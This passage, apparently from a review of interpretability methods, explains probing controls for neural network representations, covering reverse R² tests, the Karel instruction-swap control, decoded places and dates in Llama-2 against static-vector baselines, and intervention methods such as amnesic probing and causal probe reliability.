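Kutluozen and colleagues argue that successful decoding is weak evidence because it is almost inevitable with a sufficiently wide random network. If each activation is a random wavy function of the input, a linear probe with enough activations can approximate almost any smooth property of the input, because a weighted sum of enough waves can approximate almost any smooth curve. The number of activations required depends on the property but is always finite.

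They contrast this case with what they call a linear world model, in which the probed quantities account for most of the variation in the activations. This is much stronger than decodability, and stronger than Li and colleagues' definition of a world model, which doesn't restrict what else the activations contain. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests for a linear world model.

The first is reverse R², as opposed to the forward R² of an ordinary probe. The reverse probe predicts all the activations f from the labels z with the best linear fit f̂(z). Its score is

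reverse R² = 1 − E‖f − f̂(z)‖² / E‖f − mean(f)‖².

Suppose a robot vacuum's network has 100 activations with equal variance. Two of them are the robot's coordinates, and the other 98 vary for unrelated reasons. A linear probe recovers the coordinates perfectly, so forward R² is 1. But the coordinates explain only two of the 100 activations, so reverse R² is 0.02.

With k independent labels, reverse R² can be no higher than the share of the activations' variance that lies in their first k principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Dividing reverse R² by this maximum makes scores from different networks easier to compare.

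The second test, spectral concentration, looks only at those leading components. It rescales them to equal variance and averages the share of each one's variance that the labels explain linearly. A high value means the main ways the activations vary correspond to the labelled quantities. In the third test, transfer, researchers train the probe on pictures in one visual style and test it on another to see whether the same directions in the activations still encode the labels.

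Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests in a simulation with two hidden quantities. They scrambled the quantities with 256 random waves and fed the result to small networks. They trained some of these networks to report the original quantities. At a width of 1,024, every network had a forward R² of 1.000. Reverse R² was 0.99 for networks trained with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 for networks trained without it, and about 0.2 for random networks. So forward R² did not distinguish trained networks from random ones, or networks trained with the penalty from those trained without it.

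The other two tests distinguished less sharply between wide networks trained with the penalty and random ones. Spectral concentration was 1.00 with the penalty and 0.71 for random networks. Kutluozen and colleagues also fitted probes on a central range of the two quantities and tested them outside it, where R² was 1.00 with the penalty and 0.89 for random networks.

A test on real networks used cartoon scenes of four people and two animals, each drawn in an underwater style and a western style, with the positions of the six figures as labels. DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.19, about a third of its ceiling, against 0.02 with random weights. Its spectral concentration was 0.26, against 0.03 with random weights. Five other pretrained transformers also scored higher on both measures than the same networks with random weights. On photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels, DINOv3 and another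 network, CLIP, reached between 0.28 and 0.36 of their reverse-R² ceilings, against 0.07 to 0.11 with random weights. Training had clearly added structure related to the labels, but this structure was far from dominant in the activations.

The results for transfer between styles were more mixed. The correlation between DINOv3's predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, and with random weights it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. Correlation doesn't measure errors of scale, which were so large that R² across styles was as low as −58.8 before the researchers recalibrated the predictions. For CLIP, the trained network transferred barely better than the random one (0.34 against 0.31). For ResNet-50, an older type of image network, the random version transferred better than the trained one.

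The cartoons are also a poor test of whether a network has learned to represent position. A linear probe on the pixels of each picture, shrunk to 32 by 32, had a forward R² of 0.995, higher than a probe on any of the trained networks. Under Li and colleagues' definition, the positions would not count as a learned world model, because a linear function can recover them from the input.

According to Kutluozen and colleagues, a low score on their tests rules out a linear world model of the chosen quantities, but a high score doesn't establish one. In their results on images of simple shapes against a plain background, for example, DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.09 with trained weights and 0.61 with random ones. The random network's activations varied in only about two directions, and these largely followed the position and size of the shape, as the pixels do.

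A network can also score low even though it represents a quantity well. If it represents many things well, no single one can account for most of its variance. Cartoon positions were easier to decode from larger versions of DINOv3 than from smaller ones, with forward R² rising from 0.86 to 0.91, but reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. A network that encodes a quantity faithfully along a curve also scores low, because the tests are linear.

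Results also depend on how researchers code the labels. In pictures of coloured solids, the trained DINOv3 trailed its random version in reverse R² by 0.56 when the researchers coded cyclic properties as points on a circle and left out categories such as shape. When they coded every property as an ordered number, the trained model led by 0.08. The pictures and networks were the same in both comparisons, so Lee and colleagues' warning that a claim about linear representation depends on how the feature is defined applies here.

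### Changing what the instructions mean

A network may also only record its input, in which case the probe itself computes what the input implies. Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a control for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They used Karel, an educational programming language in which a robot moves around a grid. Their version has five instructions: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

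Jin and Rinard trained a language model on 500,000 random programs that control a robot on a grid, each preceded by five pairs of starting and final grids. The training text never showed the grids in between. Given new pairs, the model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time. They trained probes on the model's activations as it wrote each instruction. The labels were the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle, all computed by running the program up to that point. They report the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

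The probes could have succeeded by running the program themselves. If the activations encode only the starting grid and the instructions so far, a probe with enough capacity could learn from its labels what each instruction does and use that to compute the robot's position. Hewitt and Liang's random labels can't test this explanation because they don't follow from the program. A probe that had learned to run programs would fail on them, and so would a probe that read the robot's position from the activations.

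Jin and Rinard therefore keep the programs and the activations but change what the instructions mean. They rerun each program from the same starting grids under the new meanings, record the new states as labels and train a new probe. Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "turn right, move". The robot normally ends up one square to the east, but if left and right swap meanings, it ends up one square to the west. A probe that works from a list of instructions should learn either set of meanings equally well. If the activations encode "one square east", the original probe can read that directly, but the new probe has to convert it to "one square west".

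For the comparison to be fair, the new meanings must come from reassigning the existing ones, since an invented instruction such as a diagonal jump might be harder to learn for reasons of its own. The way instructions combine into programs must also stay the same. Jin and Rinard tried two reassignments. One swaps left and right, and the other changes all five instructions. For the state after the current instruction, the scores were:

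| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with swapped meanings, so Jin and Rinard reject the explanation that the activations contain only a record of the program. The control also gave the expected result at a point early in training when the model answered every request with the same program, nine instructions to pick up a marker. The ordinary probe scores were high because there was almost nothing to predict, but the gap between original and swapped meanings disappeared. Later in training, the gap grew as the model wrote more correct programs.

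The larger drops in the last column are hard to interpret because the full reassignment also makes the robot's direction harder to track, even from a perfect list of instructions. Four of the five instructions now turn the robot, up from two under the original meanings. Swapping left and right avoids this problem but produces smaller drops, only 1.7 points for the largest probe. We would expect a small drop even if the model tracks the robot, because the swapped path is a mirror image of the original unless an obstacle intervenes, and a flexible probe can learn to reflect the path.

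The high scores under changed meanings also suggest that the activations contain a record of the instructions, whatever else they encode. For the state two instructions earlier, the largest probe scored 85.4 with the original meanings and 83.1 with all five changed. Since there was no reason for the model to represent the changed states, the probe must have done much of the interpreting itself.

The control does not seem to rule out another explanation. The prompt includes the final grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original meanings. If the activations retain these grids, the original probe could use them to help predict the robot's position, especially near the end of a program. The grids would be less useful to a probe trained on the swapped meanings, so its score would fall even if the model never tracked the intermediate states.

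### The rival explanations each control addresses

None of these controls shows whether the network uses what the probe finds, which takes an intervention on the activations. They differ in the explanations of a high score that they can exclude:

| Control | Explanation it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | A fault in the procedure lifts even meaningless labels above chance | Whether the probe memorises items that recur in the test set |
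| Control task | The probe has enough capacity to memorise an answer for each recurring item | Whether a probe with that capacity used it on the real task |
| Description length | The probe needed a complex rule or a large share of the labels | Whether the pattern comes from training, the architecture or the input |
| Untrained network | The architecture and input produce the score without training | Whether a near-tie hides a difference in how easily probes extract the property |
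| Reverse R² and spectral concentration | The property is a minor part of a rich set of features | Whether a high score reflects learning or only a simple input |
| Transfer to a new style | The probe relies on patterns peculiar to one style | Whether the input has the same linear pattern in both styles |
| Changed instruction meanings | The activations hold only a record of the program, which the probe interprets | How much of the score comes from the probe's own interpreting |

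## Places and dates decoded from language models

A probe should predict where cities are more accurately from a trained language model than from an untrained copy, whether the trained model has learned a map or only which words tend to appear together. An untrained baseline therefore can't show which of the two the probe has found. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) claimed to have found more than word statistics. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, they reported that linear probes could extract "an actual map of the world" from Llama-2, a family of language models made by Meta. They did not claim to have found a full world model, but described what they had found as its basic ingredients.

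### The original study

Gurnee and Tegmark collected six lists of names, three with locations and three with dates. They ran each name through the model, saved the activations at its last token, and used ridge regression to predict the latitude and longitude or the date. On held-out names, at a layer 60% of the way through the network, R² was as follows:

| Names | Number | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | Llama-2, 70 billion weights |
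|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

The scores changed little when a probe with a hidden layer of 256 units replaced the linear one, or when the prompt included a request for the coordinates. They fell considerably when ten random tokens came before the name.

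The held-out names rule out a probe that has only memorised each name's location. Gurnee and Tegmark raise another possibility, that the activations contain a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could weight each feature by the country's average latitude and so place every town at the centre of its country. The model would then represent only which country a place is in, and the probe would have learned the geography from its training labels.

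One test left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. The results were measured by proximity error, the share of all names whose predicted locations are closer to a place's true location than the prediction for that place is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average error within a country was 0.071 when the training data included other places there and 0.164 when it didn't. Leaving out a borough of New York raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from guessing. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119.

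If the model had only unrelated country features, the probe could not have learned a weight for the held-out country, so the result for countries rules out that explanation. It doesn't rule out features for larger regions, such as "in West Africa", whose weights a probe could learn from neighbouring countries. Gurnee and Tegmark accept this and call the result weak evidence.

### Why word counts contain a map

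The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that correlating with locations is not the same as representing them. In *muddles about models*, he added that older methods had already extracted rough geography from text, since Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas. In *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, Ruder was friendlier to the study but also found the result unsurprising and wanted earlier models as baselines.

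Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, had already predicted the coordinates of 3,527 cities from the activations of several language models and from Word2Vec, a collection of static word vectors. Each vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, computed from the words that appear near it in text. Compared with probes trained on shuffled locations, linear probes cut the average error by 50% for Word2Vec, 36% for the language model GPT-2 and 56% for the best model, a large version of BERT. The errors were still thousands of kilometres. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that these language models were too small, but they did not test static vectors on their own lists.

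Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word counts should give such results. Their starting point is a standard measure of how strongly two words i and j are associated:

log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)),

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the words occur near each other and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate frequencies. The value is zero if they occur together only as often as chance predicts. Static word vectors are, roughly, a compressed version of the table of these values for all pairs of words.

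Karkada and colleagues prove that if places are regularly spaced and the association between two place names depends only on the distance between the places, the names' vectors vary as waves across the map. The waves that change most gradually have the largest amplitudes. A linear probe can add up these waves to approximate a coordinate, much as a sum of sine waves can approximate a straight line. With two coordinates, the paper's upper limit on the squared error shrinks roughly as 1/√r, where r is the number of waves, so quadrupling the number of waves roughly halves the limit.

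They found slow waves of this kind for the 48 contiguous American states, both in word vectors and in the activations of a language model. The pattern doesn't depend on particular pairs of words. When they deleted all data on how often the names of months occur together, the vectors for the months still formed a circle, because words such as "ski" also carry information about the season. They expect the same to hold for geography.

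The proofs cover static vectors, not language models, whose activations change with context. But they support Li and colleagues' caution that more work is needed before Gurnee and Tegmark's finding counts as a learned world model.

### Static vectors on the same names

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reanalyses the world places and historical figures data and adds the missing comparison with a baseline. The baseline represents each name as the average of its words' static vectors. With three standard collections of vectors, it reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. In the same reanalysis, the smallest Llama-2 model scored 0.87 and 0.78, close to the original results.

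Averaging words is a crude way to represent a name. The vector for "Washington" mixes a state, a city and a president. Barenholtz therefore added a baseline from Wikipedia2Vec, which has a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, fitted to predict the words around links to that article and the other articles connected with it. These entity vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. On those names only, the results were:

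| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B (language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B (language model) | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

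For year of death, the difference in R² between the entity vectors and Llama-2 is within sampling error, so an R² of 0.82 is no evidence that the model has anything beyond fixed associations between a person's name and the words that appear around it.

Llama-2 has a clear lead on coordinates, and R² understates it. The entity vectors match Pythia on R², but their typical error is twice Pythia's. R² depends on squared errors, so putting a few places on the wrong continent can lower it as much as many moderate errors. Pythia probably places most names fairly well and a few very badly.

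The entity vectors also have an unfair advantage because someone has already matched each name to the right article, whereas a language model has to work out which place is meant from the name alone. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the same source as the place names. Barenholtz accepts both points and offers the baseline as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough to produce most of the score once the referent is known. This doesn't show that Llama-2 gets its score the same way.

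Two further comparisons rule out simpler explanations for Llama-2's lead. Compressing its activations from 4,096 numbers per name to 300, the size of the static vectors, lowered R² by only 0.01 or 0.02, so little of the lead comes from the probe having more numbers to work with. Averaging the vectors that the model assigns to each name's tokens before any processing gave an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, so most of the lead comes from the later layers.

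### The group oracle

Barenholtz next asked what the extra accuracy consists of, using a predictor called an oracle because it receives part of the answer. Given a place's true country, the oracle predicts the average position of that country's places in the training data. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2's. An oracle given only a historical figure's century predicts year of death with an R² of 1.00, rounded to two decimal places.

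A small example shows how a predictor with no information about positions within countries can score so high. Suppose there are two countries with three towns each:

| Town | True latitude | Probe's prediction | Oracle's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 13 | 12 |
| A2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| A3 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| B1 | 50 | 53 | 52 |
| B2 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| B3 | 54 | 51 | 52 |

The probe gets the north-south order of the towns backwards in both countries. Its squared errors add up to 36, while guessing the overall mean of 32 every time would give 2,416, so its R² is 1 − 36/2,416, or 0.985. The oracle's squared errors add up to 16, for an R² of 0.993. Nearly all the variance lies between the countries, so how well the probe places towns within each country has little effect on R².

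To measure order within countries, Barenholtz subtracts each country's mean from both the predictions and the true values, then correlates the remainders. The probe in the example would score −1. Llama-2 scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, Pythia 0.20 and 0.12, and GloVe 0.06 and 0.05. The entity vectors scored 0.25 and 0.11 on the names they cover. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for the true country raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The same replacement would raise R² for the probe in the example.

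A probe could get a high R² by mostly reading off which country a place is in. Poor ordering of places within countries wouldn't confirm this, because an imprecise map of individual places would also order them poorly. Llama-2's median error is 758 kilometres, more than the length of Belgium, and a map that imprecise would put Belgian towns in nearly random order.

The original probe's training also did little to reward getting the order of places within a country right, because it minimised total squared error and only about 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear function could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Its R² was 0.01, but its correlation within countries was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. These figures are compatible because a correlation of 0.55 accounts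 for at most 30% of the variance within countries, or about 1% of the total.

Static word vectors also contain some of this finer information. Removing the part they could predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing a random part of the same size left them at 0.54 and 0.52. The rest could come from a map or from membership in smaller groups such as provinces. Still, the refitted probe makes it hard to argue that Llama-2's activations contain little beyond the country. Barenholtz's conclusion that every representation orders places poorly within countries is based on the original probes.

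### Leaving out whole continents

A random split of the names tests a probe on new places in familiar countries. Barenholtz also held out each of five continents in turn, training probes on places elsewhere and testing them on the held-out continent. With every representation, the probes did worse than guessing the mean. R² for latitude and longitude, respectively, was −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2, −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 for the entity vectors.

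This test is much harder than Gurnee and Tegmark's. A missing country usually has neighbours in the training data, but without the Americas a probe sees hardly any longitudes far to the west. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus consulted, pointed out that the labels also put longitude on a line from −180 to 180 degrees, whose ends don't meet. This adds to the difficulty, because Fiji and Samoa are about 10 degrees apart but their labels differ by about 350. A model that represents the globe accurately could therefore fail this test. The failure does count against the more specific claim that the activations contain latitude and longitude as two straight directions, which a probe could find using data from any part of the world.

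The results were different for dates. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods of roughly equal size and left out each in turn. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but −0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for the entity vectors. Llama-2 and the entity vectors had scored almost the same under a random split, which therefore did not reveal the difference between them. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast when they trained language models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London. Supplying coordinates as text worked best for locations in the training data, but a continuous encoding worked better in regions withheld from training.

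### Evidence that the model uses location

Static vectors produce no text, so they can't serve as a baseline for whether a model uses what a probe finds. Davis suggested a direct test based on the published map, which shows some North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. If the model used those positions, its answers about distances from these cities should contain matching errors. He strongly doubted that they would. Correct answers would be hard to interpret, though, because the probe, rather than the model, might have misplaced the cities.

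Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron whose activation rose and fell with the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing it at different values changed the decade that Llama-2 predicted for each of three famous works. They also set a neuron related to location to zero and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. In five of the top ten, the correct next word was "Europe". The neuron affects what the model writes, but a neuron that represented only "in Europe" would have the same effect.

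## Intervening on the representation a probe finds

Gurnee and Tegmark tested single neurons by fixing their values. A linear probe usually puts weight on every activation in a layer, so testing whether the network uses what the probe found requires changing many activations together. Such tests matter because trained networks encode properties that their task doesn't require.

### Properties the task doesn't need

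Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some of the networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and couldn't help with the task. They trained others on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

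Probes for tense did about equally well whether the network was trained on mixed tenses or on the past tense alone. For one type of network, accuracy was 82.9% with mixed tenses and 82.8% with the past tense alone, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers repeated the experiment with the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object, and the two scores never differed by more than three points.

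Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy for tense was only 61% to 64%, but training on mixed tenses still gave no clear advantage. The control probably left some variation in tense, because the labels from the program that sorted sentences by tense differed from the probing labels for about one sentence in ten.

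An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues gave a network pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and trained it to report whether both began with the same letter. They also inserted a c at random into half the strings. The c was noise, yet a probe identified the strings containing it with accuracy well above chance. Training did not push the network to keep or discard this information. Smaller networks kept less of it.

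### Adding and removing a direction

Let v be the probe's weight vector w divided by its length, so that v has length 1. The position of an example's activations z along this direction is v·z. Researchers mainly use two operations to change it. The first adds a multiple of the direction:

z′ = z + αv.

This raises the position by α and changes nothing at right angles to v. To give example B the position of example A, a researcher sets α = v·z_A − v·z_B. The second operation, projection, removes the direction:

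z′ = z − (v·z)v.

Every example now has position zero, so the probe gives the same answer whatever the input.

Suppose a robot vacuum's network has two activations, z = (2, 1), and a probe for how far east the robot is has the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). The probe's output is z · v = 2, so the position is 2. Adding 3v to z gives (3.8, 3.4), at position 5, and removing the component of z along v gives (0.8, −0.6), at position 0. The researcher then runs the remaining layers from the new activations and observes how the robot steers. Researchers have made comparable edits to the board representation in Othello-GPT and to simulators of Atari games.

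Removing one direction rarely removes the whole property, because a new probe can often find it along another. Amnesic probing (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) therefore repeats the projection. The researcher trains a probe, removes its directions, and trains a new probe on what is left, continuing until a probe is at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The researcher then tests the network on its original task without the removed directions.

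### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation of the probe's score | Adding the direction | Removing the direction |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses the property along this direction | The output changes as it would if the property changed | Outputs that depend on the property get worse |
| The network encodes the property but doesn't use it | No more effect than a random direction | No more effect than a random direction |
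| The network uses a different property that correlates with the label | The output may change as predicted | Performance falls, and supplying the correct labels may not restore it |
| The network uses the property but holds other copies of it | Perhaps a small effect | Perhaps no effect |

Any large enough disturbance can spoil a network's output, so researchers should compare the effect of each intervention with that of a random one. The control for adding αv is to add a random vector of length α, and the control for removing k directions is to remove k random ones. Activations may vary far more along the probe's directions than along random ones, in which case removing the probe's directions changes the activations more. A stricter control therefore matches the size of this change as well as the number of directions.

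### Removing grammar from BERT

Elazar and colleagues removed six grammatical and semantic properties from BERT's last layer. In their first experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict and got 94% of words right. The results after removal were:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Commonest label (%) | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
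|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes found phrase boundaries easily, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Removing coarse parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, compared with about 4 for random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses something along the part-of-speech directions. The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret, because removing them meant removing 738 directions from a layer with only 768 activations per word. That leaves little for any task, and the random control lowered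 performance nearly as much.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy doesn't predict how much the network depends on the property. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.09. This isn't much evidence about the relationship in general, because they tested only six properties and the number of directions removed ranged from 22 to 738. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence, since one clear case is enough to show that a property can be decodable at a given layer without the network using it there.

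To check whether they had also removed correlated properties, they gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had removed something else as well. Full recovery doesn't prove that nothing else was removed, because the retrained layer may have learned to compensate for other losses.

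In a second experiment, BERT had to predict hidden words from their context. Removing information about coarse parts of speech cut its accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. Random removal left accuracy on determiners at 84%. In some sentences "and" became "rotate" and "of" became "say". Such errors could well come from losing information about which part of speech a sentence needed.

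Belinkov contrasts these results with an earlier experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues (2018), who used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on sentences designed to test agreement, and they concluded that probes can identify features the network uses. This is compatible with Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that probes don't always do so.

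### A truth probe in Gemma

A network may use a probe's direction without using everything that contributes to it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues studied this in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) with a truth probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model factual statements and instructed it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

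They split the activations into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

z ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how active the feature is on the current input. The researchers made two rankings of the dictionary's 16,384 features, one by how closely each feature aligned with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, and one by how much a tiny change in fᵢ would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists (for example, 12 of the top 100), though chance would give fewer than one in the top 100.

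The next test subtracted selected features from the activations. Removing features on both lists changed the model's answer for up to 27% of statements. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the interventions hadn't simply broken it.

Removing 54 shared features changed 27% of answers, whereas removing 16 changed 13%. The gap between shared and probe-only features also narrowed, to 12.2% versus 8.5%, when the researchers ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Random features are an easy control to beat, because most features are inactive on any given input and subtracting them changes almost nothing. A better comparison is with the 16 features most aligned with the probe. Removing these took away more than twice as much of the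 activations' length as removing the 16 shared features, but changed only about half as many answers.

The results suggest that the model uses the probe's direction, although the title might imply otherwise. Removing the whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, but Tiwari and colleagues report no matching test with a random direction. Their attempt to find the important features from the probe's weights alone failed. A feature contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the probe's score, so a closely aligned feature that is rarely active contributes little. Removing 16 features selected by both alignment and activity changed 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction.

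It is less clear that the shared features represent truth. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and Tiwari and colleagues treat this consistency as a sign that the features drive the output. But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so few "False" answers could change. The intervention changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. Features that encouraged the model to answer "True" regardless of the facts could produce the same pattern.

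### How an intervention can mislead

An intervention can change more than the researcher intended. If carpets in the training pictures are usually dark, a probe for carpet may partly detect darkness, and adding its direction will change the network's representations of both carpet and darkness. A robot that slows down on dark floors would then slow down as predicted, even if its network did not use information about carpet.

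An intervention can also change too little. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate. The projection removes only what a linear probe can read, so later layers could rebuild the property from what remained. A network may also hold a second copy elsewhere, or have backup components that become active when the usual ones fail. Finding no effect therefore doesn't show that the network never uses the property. For instance, removing information about phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers did some harm when it had to predict hidden words.

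The edited activations may also be unlike any that a real input produces. Removing a direction sets every activation's position along it to zero, but if real inputs always give positions between 5 and 9, zero is far outside the normal range. The network's response to such activations may reveal little about how it normally works.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a less obvious failure, in which an intervention has exactly the predicted effect through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. It has three activations, h = (x, 0, x), and its output is

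y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first activation follows the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output. Let x be 1 and take the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which leaves out the third activation. The researcher adds (2, 2, 0) to move the activations to the position along v that an input of 5 would have. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5.

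The intervention takes the difference between the inputs from the first activation and writes it into the second, dormant one. The network then behaves as if its input had been 5, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that v carries the number. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between a dormant and a genuine pathway is artificial in such a small network, since rotating the coordinates can make v look like the genuine one. They consider it more meaningful in a large network, where the same rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

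They found the same effect in GPT-2 with sentences that name two people, repeat one name and should end with the other. They searched one layer for a direction that would make the model behave as if the names had appeared in the opposite order. Changing the layer's activations along this direction cut the model's preference for the correct name by 47% on average. But replacing all of the layer's activations with those from the reordered sentence slightly increased the preference, which suggests that the layer doesn't normally pass this information on.

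A useful test is to delete the part of the direction that later layers can't read. In GPT-2, this reduced the effect from 47% to 13.5%. For a direction in the model's main stream of activations, where earlier work suggested the information travels, the same deletion reduced the effect only from 141% to 128%. An effect above 100% means that the model, on average, scores the wrong name higher than the right one. An ordinary probe is probably less vulnerable to this illusion, because a dormant activation doesn't help it predict the labels. The risk is greater when researchers choose a direction for its effect on the output, as they did here.

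### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure how well an intervention changes the intended property and leaves others unchanged. Their test task is choosing the right verb in sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where "locks" is correct because "boy" is singular. The intervention should change the represented number of the subject but not that of the nearer noun, "keys".

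To check this, they train separate validation probes for both properties, on sentences the intervention's probes haven't seen. In these sentences the number of one noun gives no clue to the number of the other. The distance δ between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. For an intervention that should change the property to a chosen value,

completeness = 1 − δ(probabilities after, target).

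The target gives the chosen value a probability of 1. For an intervention that should remove a property with k possible values, the target gives each value the same probability, and the formula multiplies δ by k/(k − 1) so that scores still range from 0 to 1. For a property that should stay the same,

selectivity = 1 − δ(probabilities after, probabilities before) / m,

where m is the largest distance possible from the original probabilities. This has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either of them is low.

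Suppose an intervention is meant to make "boy" plural. If the validation probe afterwards gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6, then δ is 0.2, m is 0.8 and selectivity is 0.75. Reliability is then about 0.82.

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT. INLP is the repeated projection used in amnesic probing, and RLACE is another method for removing a property. AlterRep uses the same kind of probes as INLP but pushes activations across to the other value, much like adding a direction. The remaining three adjust the activations until a nonlinear probe changes its answer. At the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting, the scores were:

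| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (nonlinear) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack (nonlinear) | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD (nonlinear) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP (removal) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (removal) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method did well on both counts at every layer. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in the first nine layers, and AlterRep in the last three. More reliable interventions also tended to affect BERT's choice of verb more. Without intervention, BERT chose correctly 98.6% of the time, but with AlterRep at the last layer it almost always chose wrongly, as we would expect if it used the subject's grammatical number.

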